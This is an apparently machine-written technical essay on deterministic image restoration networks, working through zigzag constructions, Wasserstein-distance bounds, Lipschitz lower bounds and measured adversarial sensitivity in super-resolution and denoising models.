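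All of them are consistent, because the first coordinate is Y itself, and the square root keeps every output inside the disk. The number α sets how fast the output swings up and down.

At α = 1 the outputs form a gentle S-shaped curve that stays in the lower left and upper right quarters of the disk, within 0.46 above or below the centre line. At α = 50 the curve makes about 16 full waves. Its slope in the middle of the disk reaches 50 instead of 1, and moving the input by 0.06 there takes the output from the bottom of the disk to the top.

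Ohayon and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from each method and compared them with 1,000 random points of the disk. Both methods had almost perfect precision. Recall was almost perfect at α = 50 but much lower at α = 1, because a gentle curve misses most of the disk. A small network they trained as a GAN on the same problem also learned to zigzag, although no term in its loss required steepness.

The sine wave's outputs are still not distributed like the points in the disk. The wave flattens near its peaks, so when α is large, about 29% of the outputs lie in the outermost tenth of the available height, compared with only 10% of the true points. Raising α further does not fix this, but replacing the sine wave with a zigzag of straight lines does, because the zigzag's outputs are spread evenly over the available height.

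### The unit square, worked in full

For the straight zigzag, Ohayon and colleagues use a point X = (X₁, X₂) whose two coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The measurement is Y = X₁, so it contains no information about X₂. The method returns X̂ = (Y, G_f(Y)) with

G_f(y) = (1/π) · arccos(cos(2πfy))

where f is a whole number. The function arccos(cos θ) rises from 0 to π and falls back to 0 in straight lines of slope 1 and −1. G_f therefore runs between 0 and 1 with a slope of 2f up or down, and crosses the square 2f times.

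Finding one way to move the points of the square onto the zigzag is enough to bound the Wasserstein-2 distance. Ohayon and colleagues cut the square into 2f vertical strips of width 1/(2f), each containing one straight line of the zigzag, and slide every point horizontally until it meets the line in its strip. The moved points then have the same distribution along the zigzag as the outputs. No point moves more than 1/(2f), so the distance shrinks to zero as f grows.

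Ohayon and colleagues stop there, but their map also gives a rate, which they do not state. Within a strip, measure horizontal position as a fraction of the width. A point starts at a fraction u, which is uniform between 0 and 1. It ends at a fraction v, which equals either its height or one minus its height, and so is also uniform and independent of u. The mean of (u − v)² for two such numbers is 1/6. The mean squared move is therefore (1/(2f))² · 1/6, and

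W₂ ≤ 1/(2f√6) ≈ 0.204/f

| Method | Slope | Input change that takes the output from 0 to 1 | Wasserstein-2 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always return height ½ (MMSE estimator) | 0 | none | 0.289 |
| Zigzag, f = 1 | 2 | 0.5 | at most 0.204 |
| Zigzag, f = 10 | 20 | 0.05 | at most 0.0204 |
| Zigzag, f = 100 | 200 | 0.005 | at most 0.00204 |

Getting ten times closer requires a slope ten times as steep. For every f, the zigzag has a mean squared error of 1/6, the same as a posterior sampler and twice the MMSE estimator's 1/12.

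At f = 100, the inputs 0.500, 0.5025 and 0.505 give the heights 0, ½ and 1. The network in effect uses the later decimal places of the measurement as its random seed. Someone who sees only the outputs can't distinguish those digits from random ones, but an attacker can set them.

In *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, Bailey and Telgarsky (2018) studied networks that turn a few random numbers into outputs with more dimensions, and they used the same kind of zigzag to fill a square. They also proved that a curve with N straight pieces stays at least a constant divided by N away from the uniform distribution on the square. The zigzag above has N = 2f pieces, so another curve could reduce the number of swings only by a constant factor. If the output has m more dimensions than the input, the lower bound falls only as N to the power −1/m, so halving it takes 2ᵐ times as many pieces.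 Block averaging removes 15 numbers for every one it keeps, though natural images occupy far less of the pixel space than a uniform distribution would.

Deep networks can build zigzags with few weights. At f = 1 the graph is a single tent, and feeding its output into the same tent again doubles the number of teeth. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, applying the tent s times takes s + 1 layers and 11s − 3 non-zero weights (*High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). Eight applications make 128 teeth with a slope of 256, using 85 non-zero weights. *Constructive Universal High-Dimensional Distribution Generation through Deep ReLU Networks* (Perekrestenko, Müller and Bölcskei, 2020) extends the method beyond uniform squares, turning one uniform random number into a close approximation of any two-dimensional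 distribution whose density has no abrupt jumps.

### Gaps between natural images

Unlike the disk and the square, the space of natural images has holes, because there are blends between two valid faces that look like neither. Ohayon and colleagues model this with points between two concentric ellipses, where the inner ellipse is a forbidden region. A continuous method cannot jump across it. One of their hand-made curves avoids the hole but misses part of the valid region, which lowers its recall. Another reaches more of the valid region by crossing the hole, which lowers its precision. They conclude that a continuous deterministic method, however erratic, can never approach perfect perceptual quality in this problem.

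That conclusion is too strong if the Wasserstein distance is the measure. A curve can cross the hole steeply enough to make the share of inputs that land inside it as small as one likes. *Dense Sets of Joint Distributions Appearing in Filtration Enlargements, Stochastic Control* (Lacker, 2018) reviews the general result that, if no single measurement has positive probability, pairing Y with a continuous function of Y can approximate the true joint distribution of X and Y arbitrarily closely. This covers the ellipses, where the network only has to choose the second coordinate. A continuous method that reaches both sides of the hole must still sometimes land in it, and making this rare requires more sensitivity.

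The original two-image world violates Lacker's condition because one measurement has all the probability, which is why a deterministic network cannot succeed there. Strictly speaking, digital photographs violate it too, because pixels have only 256 levels. But even a 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the number of possible inputs is enormous and a network can exploit the fine differences between them. A discontinuous function can even reproduce the distribution of X exactly while its joint distribution with Y comes arbitrarily close to that of X and Y. By the theorem of Ohayon and colleagues, such a function must be slightly inconsistent.

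### Why the usual scores miss the zigzag

The zigzag is a line without thickness, so a random point of the square has zero probability of lying on it. Its recall under the strict definition is therefore zero for every f. Anyone who knew the formula could recognise every output from its coordinates, so the total-variation distance stays at its maximum of 1 even as the Wasserstein distance falls towards zero. A deterministic network can likewise be close to natural images in Wasserstein distance and as far away as possible in total variation. For pictures, the Wasserstein distance is the more sensible measure here, since an image that differs invisibly from a natural one looks natural.

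The measured recall in the disk was almost perfect because of how researchers estimate it. They draw a circle around each output that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other outputs, and count a real point as covered if it falls inside any circle. Ohayon and colleagues used k = 5. With 1,000 outputs spread over the disk, a typical circle has a radius of about 0.07, while neighbouring strokes of the zigzag at α = 50 are about 0.06 apart, so the circles fill the gaps. At α = 1 the outputs crowd onto a short curve, the circles shrink to a radius of about 0.01, and most of the disk stays uncovered. Tens of thousands of samples would expose the gaps at α = 50, and measured recall would then fall towards its true value of zero. Precision and recall also don't measure how often outputs land in each region, so they don't reflect the crowding of the sine wave near the edge.

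FID has a different weakness because it compares only means and covariances. In the unit square, for every whole number f, the outputs have the same mean as the true points, the same variance in each coordinate, and no correlation between the coordinates. A Fréchet distance on the raw coordinates is therefore exactly zero even at f = 1, when the outputs form two straight lines. Real FID makes the same comparison on much richer features than coordinates.

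Ohayon and colleagues conclude that with finite samples it can be difficult or even impossible to distinguish an erratic deterministic method from the real distribution. A deterministic network can therefore have a low FID without contradicting the theorem. The FID doesn't show how the network achieves that score, so one has to look at what happens around a single input.

### Sampling faces from a deterministic network

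If a network fills the space by zigzagging, small changes to one input should produce many of the images that fit it. In the unit square at f = 100, the inputs within 0.005 of a given y produce every height from 0 to 1 equally often, which is exactly the posterior. Ohayon and colleagues looked for this behaviour in GFPGAN in 2024, and altered versions of one small picture produced faces that differed in gender and hair. They credit the idea of imitating random sampling this way to a 2023 study of low-dose CT scans by Gandikota and colleagues, which had not fully demonstrated it.

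The method is a farthest-point search. It starts from the ordinary output f(y) and uses the gradient attack to look for a slightly altered input whose output is as far as possible from f(y). Each later round looks for an input whose output has the largest average squared distance from f(y) and all the outputs found so far. Every round takes 150 attack steps and may change the input by at most 8 grey levels per pixel, which is hard to see in the noisy face pictures.

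For each face, Ohayon and colleagues show five outputs, including the ordinary one. All are sharp and seem to fit the small picture. Amplified texture alone could explain the changes in hair, but a change of gender suggests the network is moving between different candidate images. A user who has only a deterministic network could use the same search to find which details of a restoration are guesses.

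This evidence is qualitative, as Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge. They show a handful of faces and report no score for how well the varied outputs fit the input. The search also looks for extreme outputs instead of sampling at random, so how often a feature appears among them does not estimate its posterior probability. A stricter test would apply many small random changes to the input and compare the resulting mix of faces with the output of a good posterior sampler. GFPGAN could well fail this test, because random changes may produce much less variety than the search found. In the unit square the input is a single number, so every small change moves the output, but a small face has 3,072 pixel values, and the network's output may change sharply in only a few directions among them.

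## How sensitive must such a network become?

The zigzag comes close to perfection by being steep, and in 2024 Ohayon and colleagues proved that any deterministic network that comes as close must also be steep. Their theorem holds for every non-invertible degradation, including noisy ones, and for outputs that agree only roughly with the inputs. The 2023 argument by Ohayon and colleagues assumed a noiseless degradation and outputs that agree perfectly with the inputs.

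### The lower bound

For any deterministic network f, the theorem gives

Lip(f) ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant, taken over inputs that can really occur. W is the Wasserstein distance between the pairs (output, input) and the pairs (true image, input). To find it, write each pair as one long list of numbers, with the pixels of the image followed by those of the measurement, and match every restored pair with a true pair. W is the average length of these matches under the best possible matching. A match is short only if the two images nearly agree and the two measurements nearly agree as well. (The theorem also covers versions of W that average a higher power of the lengths. The steps below use the plain average.)

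The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the images, the degradation, how one measures length, and a ceiling γ, which can be any positive number. For each γ, the same two constants work for every deterministic network whose W is at most γ.

Cutting W to a quarter doubles the leading term, because √(W/4) is half of √W. If both constants equal 1, for illustration, a network with W = 0.04 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 5 − 1 = 4, one with W = 0.01 has at least 9, and one with W = 0.0025 has at least 19. As W approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. As W increases, the bound falls, reaching zero at W = (m₁/m₂)². Beyond that point the theorem no longer restricts the network, so a blurry network can be perfectly stable.

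### The proof in four steps

The unit square, where the measurement gives only a point's horizontal position, makes a convenient test case.

The proof first quantifies non-invertibility. For some measurements, the posterior is not concentrated on a single image, so the proof picks two different images, a distance d apart, such that the posterior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of each. The balls of radius d/4 around these images form two sets of candidates, and any image in one set is at least d/2 from any image in the other.

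The gap d/2 varies between measurements and could be tiny for some of them. Ohayon and colleagues therefore group the ambiguous measurements by whether the gap is at least 1, at least 1/2, at least 1/3 and so on. Every ambiguous measurement belongs to at least one group, and the ambiguous measurements together have positive probability, so at least one group must also have positive probability. Within that group, every gap is at least some fixed positive number β. The same argument gives a common lower limit k on the posterior probability of each ball.

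The result is a set S of measurements with some probability q. Each y in S has two sets of candidate images that lie at least β apart, each with posterior probability at least k. In the unit square, the lowest and highest quarters of the heights give β = 1/2, k = 1/4 and q = 1.

**Few matches are long.** In the best matching between true and restored pairs, the average match has length W. By Markov's inequality, at most 1/k of the matches can be k or more times as long as the average. If the average is 0.01, for example, at most one match in ten can be 0.1 or longer. Ohayon and colleagues set the cut-off at t√W, where t is a number they choose later, so the share of matches at least that long is at most W/(t√W) = √W/t.

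**Both sets have close partners.** A measurement in S is bad if no true pair that combines it with an image from its first candidate set has a match shorter than the cut-off. At least a share k of a bad measurement's probability is then in long matches, so the limit on long matches means that bad measurements have a total probability of at most √W/(kt). A large enough t keeps this below q/2 for every W up to γ, and this is the only step that uses the ceiling on W. The same holds for the second candidate set. The bad measurements for each set therefore make up less than half of S, so some measurements are good for both sets.

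**Nearby inputs, distant outputs.** Take one such measurement y. It has a candidate x₁ in the first set, and the true pair (x₁, y) lies within t√W of some restored pair (f(y₁), y₁). It also has a candidate x₂ in the second set, and (x₂, y) lies within t√W of some (f(y₂), y₂). The inputs y₁ and y₂ are both close to y, so they are at most 2t√W apart. The outputs f(y₁) and f(y₂) are close to x₁ and x₂, which are at least β apart, so the outputs are at least β − 2t√W apart. Dividing the second distance by the first gives

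Lip(f) ≥ (β − 2t√W)/(2t√W) = (β/2t) · 1/√W − 1

For ordinary Euclidean lengths, m₁ is therefore β/(2t) and m₂ is 1. Other ways of measuring length multiply these by fixed factors.

Only the last step relies on the network being deterministic. Given the same input, a stochastic network can return an output near x₁ on one run and near x₂ on another, so y₁ and y₂ may coincide, leaving no ratio to bound. In the deterministic case, natural images can produce both y₁ and y₂, so a developer cannot confine the instability to inputs that no camera would record.

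The result resembles an older trade-off between accuracy and stability, which Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Troublesome Kernel*. Suppose two images are 100 units apart but their measurements differ by only 0.1. A method that restores both to within 5 units has outputs at least 90 apart, and so a Lipschitz constant of at least 900. Ohayon and colleagues point out that such instability comes from restoring particular images more accurately than their measurements justify. A developer can avoid it by accepting a larger error, for instance by returning the average of the candidate images. The newer theorem doesn't require accuracy on any individual image. It applies even to a network that always picks the wrong candidate, provided its inputs and outputs together look like real pairs.

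### A denoiser for single numbers

Ohayon and colleagues tested the prediction on a problem where they could estimate W directly. The clean "image" X and the noise N are single numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the measurement is Y = X + N. Given Y = y, X is normally distributed with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71. On a plot of X against Y, the true pairs form an elliptical cloud, but a deterministic network's outputs can only form a curve through it.

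The denoiser f is a small network of seven fully connected layers, and so is the discriminator, which receives each clean or restored number together with its measurement. The denoiser's training loss is

L_CGAN + λ · E[(f(Y) − f(Y + Z))²]

The first term is the conditional GAN loss, which favors a small W, and the second is the robustness loss, with weight λ. Z is a random change with mean 0 and variance 0.2, so a typical change is about 0.45. A network that returned the same number for every input would have the smallest robustness loss. Ohayon and colleagues trained one denoiser for each of four values of λ (0, 0.01, 1 and 10) on 100,000 example pairs.

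They measured the gain as the average of |f(y) − f(y + z)| / |z| over the validation set, with z drawn in the same way as Z. For the joint distance, they drew 10,000 true and 10,000 restored pairs and found the matching between the two sets with the smallest total length, where the length of a match is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates.

At λ = 0 the learned curve swings up and down across the cloud, much like that of the GAN trained on the disk. As λ rises to 10, the curve swings less, the average gain falls from roughly 4 to near zero, and the joint distance grows from around 0.4 to 0.6.

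The fall in gain is expected, since the robustness loss penalises the same random changes that the gain measures. The rise in joint distance is more informative, because it is the trade-off that the theorem predicts. The swings at λ = 0 are also informative. A straight line with a gentle slope can reproduce the distribution of X exactly, but it doesn't cover most of the cloud, and the conditional discriminator can detect this.

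Random changes are a weak test for photographs, but they work better here because a single number can only move up or down. They still tend to understate the curve's steepness, because a change of 0.45 can span a whole swing of the curve and end at a similar height, which counts as a low gain.

Ohayon and colleagues describe the measured gain as inversely proportional to the joint distance, but this is best read loosely. Four networks are too few to distinguish 1/W from the theorem's 1/√W, and the theorem gives a bound for the worst pair of inputs, while the experiment averages over random ones.

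### Unknown constants

Nobody has computed m₁ for photographs. It depends on β, k and q, which describe how far apart the plausible originals of a picture lie and how probable they are. The proof establishes that these numbers exist by sorting measurements into infinitely many groups, but it doesn't show how to calculate them. Calculating them would require the posterior over natural images, which is hard for restoration methods to learn.

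W is also unknown for photographs, which is why Ohayon and colleagues used the joint FID to compare super-resolution networks. So no one can evaluate the formula for a real network. Every existing network may even have a W above (m₁/m₂)², in which case the theorem would not yet restrict any of them. The theorem proves that networks must become fragile at some point as they approach perfection, but the evidence that GAN-trained networks are already fragile comes from measurement.

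For simpler problems, explicit constants are available. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) derives one for generators, networks that turn a random seed into data, when the data form two bell-shaped clusters. The less probability there is between the clusters, the steeper the generator has to be. In one dimension, the optimal-transport map has the smallest Lipschitz constant of all maps that produce the data. If the seed is standard normal and the clusters are equally likely, with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, the slope of that map midway between them works out at

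σ · exp(d²/(8σ²))

For σ = 1, that is about 90 when d = 6 and about 2,980 when d = 8. A deterministic restoration network has no seed, but the fine digits of its input can serve as one. Natural images probably have similar gaps between them. The bound of Ohayon and colleagues grows only in proportion to β and does not depend on how empty the gap is, so it may be far too low for images with large gaps.

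Attacking a real network gives a lower bound on its sensitivity without any of these constants. In one of Ohayon and colleagues' examples, an attack limited to one grey level changed the output of the GAN-trained SwinIR by a typical 19 grey levels, compared with 7 for the accuracy-trained version. Unlike m₁/√W, these bounds have an absolute scale, but only a theorem can show how stable a different network of the same quality could be.

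### The square root is too weak

The bound also grows more slowly than it needs to. Ohayon and colleagues chose a cut-off of t√W in the second step of the proof. If one chooses sW instead, with a fixed number s, Markov's inequality limits the share of long matches to 1/s. The third step then works for any s above 2/(kq), with no need for the ceiling γ, and the fourth step gives

Lip(f) ≥ kqβ/(4W) − 1

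Now cutting W to a quarter multiplies the leading term by four. The printed theorem contains the same result implicitly, because one may set γ to the network's own W, and the proof then allows a smaller t and so a larger m₁. Ohayon and colleagues do note that the bound loosens as γ grows.

In the unit square example, the zigzag with f cycles has a slope of about 2f, and sliding points sideways onto it gives the bound W ≤ 0.236/f on the joint distance.

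| Cycles f | Actual slope | W (at most) | Printed bound, γ = 0.1 | Bound with cut-off sW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0236 | no restriction | 0.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.00236 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.000236 | 5.4 | 132 |

At f = 1,000, the revised bound is still about 15 times smaller than the actual slope, but it grows at the same rate. The printed bound falls further behind the slope as f increases.

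For pictures, the required sensitivity probably grows faster than 1/W as W shrinks. When a measurement has n numbers, the network's possible outputs form at most an n-dimensional surface, and a Lipschitz constant of K limits the size of that surface to roughly Kⁿ. If the image has m further numbers, all spread evenly over a cube, the region within W of the surface has a volume of roughly Kⁿ · Wᵐ. This region must fill most of the cube, so K must grow at least as fast as W to the power −m/n. In the unit square, m and n are both 1, so the rate is 1/W. For 4× block averaging, m/n is 15, and quartering W would multiply the required K by about a billion. Real photographs are far from evenly spread, so an increase that large is unlikely, but the calculation suggests that the required sensitivity rises faster when a degradation removes more information.

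The average gain can't determine the rate for images either. Plots of K̄ against joint FID show only how the two vary together in existing networks, and there is no known way to convert joint FID into W.

### One sensitive pair or many?

As stated, the theorem promises only a single sensitive pair of inputs, which users may never encounter. Discussing whether there are more requires a measure of sensitivity at a particular input, and Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, define a suitable one. Their worst-case gain at y within radius r is the largest value of

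‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖ / ‖δ‖

over all changes δ no longer than r. (For stochastic models, they keep the random seed fixed.) The Lipschitz constant is what remains after taking the worst input and the worst radius.

The proof in fact yields more than the theorem states. Make the third step stricter by choosing s = 20/(kq), ten times the previous value. The bad measurements for each candidate set then have a probability of at most q/20, so at least 90% of S is good for both sets. Each of these measurements y has y₁ and y₂ within sW of it, with outputs at least β − 2sW apart. At least one of those outputs must differ from f(y) itself by half that amount. The worst-case gain at y within radius sW is therefore at least

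kqβ/(40W) − 1

The leading term is a tenth of the earlier one, but the bound now holds at 90% of the measurements in S. It still grows without limit as W shrinks, and one can raise the 90% to any share below 100% by making the constant smaller. A deterministic network that gets ever closer to perfect joint quality must therefore become unstable around almost all ambiguous measurements. Ohayon and colleagues use experiments to argue that the instability is widespread, but don't draw this conclusion from their proof.

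How close a network has to be before this happens again depends on unknown constants, so the experiments are still needed. K̄ is an average over 100 photographs, so one outlier could raise it, but the range of pixel values limits by how much. No output can move by more than 255 grey levels per pixel, so if the attack uses its full limit of one grey level, a single photograph adds at most about 2.6 to the average. A per-pixel average well above that has to come from several photographs. The median gain would be a more direct check, but Ohayon and colleagues do not report it.

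Another line of theory bounds average steepness from the start. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, study generators and ask how large their gradients must be on average over the seed, without assuming that a Lipschitz constant exists. Their main tool for a Gaussian seed Z is the Poincaré inequality,

Var(T(Z)) ≤ E[‖∇T(Z)‖²]

where T is one coordinate of the generator's output. An output that varies a lot needs a gradient that is large in the mean square, and one bad spot of negligible probability cannot supply it. They prove a second kind of bound for data with well-separated clusters, where the nearly empty region between clusters forces large gradients even if the overall variance is modest.

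These results concern networks that start from noise, but the inequality also applies to a restoration network with random jitter added to its input. If the jitter has standard deviation σ in every pixel and makes an output pixel vary with standard deviation v, the root-mean-square length of that output pixel's gradient is at least v/σ. In the denoiser for single numbers, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71 and the jitter has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the outputs around each y varied as much as the posterior does, the root-mean-square slope would have to be at least 1.6, whereas the slope of the MMSE estimator is 0.5 everywhere.

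It is unknown whether real networks meet this condition. As noted for GFPGAN, random jitter may change the output far less than a deliberate search does, in which case the inequality sets only a low minimum for the average gradient.

### Finding the sensitive pair

Ohayon and colleagues write that their result makes good deterministic networks necessarily more susceptible to adversarial attacks. Strictly, it proves only that a damaging input change exists. The proof doesn't give an attacker a way to compute y₁ and y₂, because it defines them through the best matching between two unknown distributions.

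A gradient attack may also fail to reveal a large Lipschitz constant. A network shaped like a staircase has an infinite Lipschitz constant because its output jumps at the edge of each step, but its gradient is zero everywhere else, so an attacker starting in the middle of a step has no direction to follow. If the network is instead shaped like a fine zigzag, with 100 cycles in the unit square, the gradient is steep but points the right way for a distance of at most 0.005 before the output reverses direction.

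The distance between the two inputs in the proof also matters. It is at most 2t√W, and nobody knows how many grey levels that is for photographs. An attacker who has to store the altered picture in an 8-bit file cannot change any pixel by less than one grey level, so they could not exploit sensitivity at a finer scale. If the distance were large, the change might be visible.

The measured gain is the better evidence on these points. An ordinary gradient attack, limited to changes of one grey level, caused large output changes in the super-resolution networks that produce natural-looking images, though the attacker needed the networks' weights. Their sensitive pairs are therefore not too well hidden or too close together to matter. A low measured gain proves much less, since the search may have missed the inputs where the output changes sharply.

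The opposite approach is to prove an upper limit on how much a network can amplify changes to its input. Hotegni and colleagues derive such limits for restoration models that follow a learned flow, but caution that a given model may amplify changes far less than its limit allows. Because the lower bound has unknown constants and the upper bound may be much too high, the only figures for how a particular network behaves come from attacking it.

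## Can a deterministic network look natural and stay stable?

The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant applies to joint perceptual quality. Perceptual quality alone is a weaker requirement, because it ignores which input each output came from. Ohayon and colleagues therefore raised an objection to their own result in 2024. If a deterministic method can have perfect perceptual quality, a low error and a small Lipschitz constant, there seems to be no reason to want an erratic one. Such a method exists for the denoiser of single numbers.

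### A stable denoiser with the right outputs

In that example, the measurement Y = X + N has a variance of 2, half from the clean number and half from the noise. The MMSE estimator returns Y/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. But its outputs have a variance of only 0.5, compared with 1 for the clean numbers, so they bunch around zero, which is the one-dimensional version of blur.

Multiplying Y by 1/√2 instead of 1/2 corrects the spread. Y/√2 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, exactly like X, so its perceptual quality is perfect. Its squared error is

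0.5 + 2 · (1/√2 − 1/2)² ≈ 0.586

where the second term is the average squared gap between the output and the MMSE estimate. The Lipschitz constant is 1/√2, or 0.707, so the method shrinks every change to its input. The posterior sampler returns Y/2 + W, where W is fresh normal noise with variance 0.5.

| Method | Output change per unit of input change | Output variance (truth: 1) | Squared error | Variance of Y − X̂ (truth: 1) | Joint distance |
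| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMSE estimator, Y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Y/√2 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Posterior sampler, Y/2 + W | 0.5 (same W) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

The joint distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the pairs (output, input) and (true number, input), which has an exact formula for normal distributions. By this measure Y/√2 is no better than the blurry MMSE estimator, even though only Y/√2 produces outputs with the same distribution as the true numbers. Both methods give straight lines on the plot of X against Y, and every straight line is at least about 0.62 from the true pairs, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem.

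### What the stable denoiser gives up

A denoiser splits the measurement Y into a clean part, X̂, and a residual, Y − X̂, which it treats as noise. The true noise has variance 1 and is independent of X. When the denoiser outputs Y/√2, the residual has a variance of only 0.17 and always equals 0.414 times the output, so it is completely dependent on it. This denoiser leaves part of the noise in its output.

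Ohayon and colleagues prove that this is a general test of consistency for additive noise. A denoiser is a posterior sampler exactly when its outputs are distributed like natural images, and its residual is independent of the output and distributed like the real noise. A deterministic denoiser with natural outputs can only approach the residual condition by becoming erratic. Y/√2 also returns each clean number for only one measurement, whereas a real clean image can produce many noisy ones.

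The low average error hides a second cost. For a given measurement y, the squared error of Y/√2 is

0.5 + 0.043y²

while the posterior sampler's is 1.0 for every y. Y/√2 becomes the worse of the two once |y| exceeds 3.41, which happens for about 1.6% of measurements. At that point its output is one posterior standard deviation away from the posterior mean, and the gap keeps growing with |y|. At y = 5 the error is 1.57. The share of badly served inputs also rises with the noise. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, the corresponding method does worse than the sampler on about 17% of measurements. Ohayon and colleagues describe this as sacrificing unlikely measurements to serve likely ones, and leave open whether it also happens with images.

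### When the loss of consistency matters

Y/√2 is arguably the better choice for someone who wants a cleaner holiday photograph. Its average error is much lower than the sampler's, and each output, taken alone, is consistent with its measurement, because normally distributed noise can have any size.

The loss matters more to someone who measures things in the restored picture. At y = 4, the best estimate of the clean value is 2, but Y/√2 always returns 2.83. A posterior sampler is also off by about 0.7 on a typical run, but its outputs average 2, so a user can average out the error by taking several of them. With Y/√2, anyone who inspects the residual to check that the denoiser removed only noise would find a faint copy of the picture.

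Inconsistency is more serious with a noiseless degradation such as block averaging because, as Ohayon and colleagues pointed out in 2023, an output that doesn't shrink back to the input can't be the true image. By their theorem, the posterior sampler is the only consistent method with perfect perceptual quality, so any method that matches the sampler's realism with a lower error must produce some outputs that contradict their inputs. How much this matters depends on the size of the contradiction, and few users would have reason to care about one within the 45 dB tolerance of the super-resolution challenges.

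### The most accurate natural-looking method

Y/√2 is a special case of a general recipe that Freirich, Michaeli and Meir derive in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*. The squared error of any method is D*, the error of the MMSE estimator, plus the average squared distance between the method's output and the MMSE output. Since D* is fixed, the most accurate method with perfect perceptual quality first computes the MMSE outputs, then rearranges them into natural images while moving them as little as possible (optimal transport). The average squared distance moved is P*², the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between MMSE outputs and natural images, so the total error is D* + P*². For the single numbers, P* is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, which gives 0.586 again. Flow networks such as the one in *Efficient Image Restoration via Latent Consistency Flow Matching* (2025)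 approximate these two steps.

Freirich and colleagues show that the optimum can be deterministic if the MMSE outputs have a density, meaning roughly that they spread out in every direction of image space. They also show that, in a setting they consider reasonable for natural images, posterior sampling is already optimal only if the image splits into one part that the measurement reveals exactly and another about which it reveals nothing. The unit square from the zigzag example splits this way, into a known horizontal position and an unknown height, so transport is no more accurate than posterior sampling there. Freirich and colleagues expect that real restoration problems don't split this way, and so that most posterior samplers have a larger error than perfect realism requires.

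None of this limits how steep the transport can be. For normal distributions one can work it out, and if the frequencies of an image behave independently, the recipe becomes very simple. It multiplies each frequency of the measurement by

(standard deviation in clean images) / (standard deviation in measurements)

With plain additive noise, the measurements always vary more than the clean images, so every factor is below 1. The escape therefore works for images with any number of pixels, at least as far as a normal distribution describes them.

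### Degradations that destroy detail

Blur changes the result. Suppose that some fine texture has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels in clean images, that blurring leaves 1% of it, and that the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The measured texture then has a standard deviation of 1.005, almost all of it noise. To restore the original standard deviation, the deterministic method multiplies the measured texture by 9.95, so its realistic texture is mostly amplified sensor noise. A posterior sampler for the same problem changes its output by only 0.99 per unit of input change, because its texture comes from the seed. The deterministic method's squared error is 180, which is 9% lower than the sampler's 198, but its output is ten times as sensitive to changes in the input.

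If the blur removes the texture completely, even that small advantage disappears. Freirich and colleagues describe a whole set of optimal methods for normal distributions, which in this case includes two opposite methods. One is deterministic but unstable, because it amplifies the measured noise tenfold. The other is stable but not deterministic, because it ignores the measured noise and adds fresh random texture. Both have perfect perceptual quality and a squared error of 200, so a network trained only for accuracy and perceptual quality may well learn to use the noise in its input as a seed.

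In noiseless super-resolution, the network doesn't even have noise to amplify. The outputs of a linear deterministic method can't vary in more directions than the measurement has numbers, so Freirich and colleagues add a random component when the measurement is smaller than the image. A nonlinear network could zigzag instead, but it would have to be steep, as the unit square illustrates. For degradations that remove detail, requiring perceptual quality can therefore force a deterministic network to be sensitive, even without requiring consistency.

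A deterministic network might still look natural and stay stable. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona and colleagues cite evidence that natural images lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than pixels. If so, the 3,072 pixel values of a small input face may be enough for the network to produce every natural face without its output swinging back and forth as the input changes. Whether the output can change smoothly depends on the shape of that surface, especially its gaps.

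### Separated clusters

A variant of the denoiser shows what gaps do. Replace the single bell curve of clean numbers with two equally likely ones, each with standard deviation 1 and with centres a distance d apart, and keep the noise as before. On a line, optimal transport preserves order, so the most accurate method with perfect outputs sends the lowest 10% of measurements to the lowest 10% of clean numbers, and so on. Its slope midway between the clusters is the density of measurements there divided by the density of clean numbers, which works out at

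0.707 · exp(d²/16)

The MMSE estimator also becomes steeper, because near the midpoint a small change in y shifts the odds from one cluster to the other. Its slope at the midpoint is 0.5 + d²/16.

| Distance between centres | Slope of the MMSE estimator | Slope with perfect outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.75 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 39 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 366 |

With no separation, the method outputs Y/√2 and is perfectly stable. At a separation of 8, its Lipschitz constant is 39, but the slope can exceed 2.5 only where the output is between −1 and 1, which happens for about one measurement in 740. This instability is much milder than the kind that joint perceptual quality requires, which affects almost all ambiguous measurements as a network approaches perfection. An attacker who can choose which pictures to attack could still exploit the milder instability.

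If the region between the clusters is completely empty, no continuous method with a finite Lipschitz constant can have perfect outputs. Salmona and colleagues calculate how far off it must be when its input is standard normal. For two equally likely clusters separated by a gap D, and a Lipschitz constant of at most K, the total-variation distance from the true distribution is at least

Φ(D/2K) − ½

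where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. With a gap of 10, this comes to 0.19 for K = 10 and 0.02 for K = 100. Making the network ten times as steep removes about nine tenths of the unavoidable error. The bound is weaker when one cluster is much more common than the other.

Salmona and colleagues also trained generators on 50,000 numbers from two clusters. With centres 20 apart, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress data and regenerate it) put many outputs in the gap. A GAN left the gap empty but lost parts of the true distribution. When they held the GAN's Lipschitz constant below 1, it generated only one cluster. With constants of about 5, 15 and 25, it generated both, but was also more likely to lose parts of the distribution during training. A generator whose Lipschitz constant is too small therefore loses either precision or recall.

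### A hole is easier to avoid than a gap

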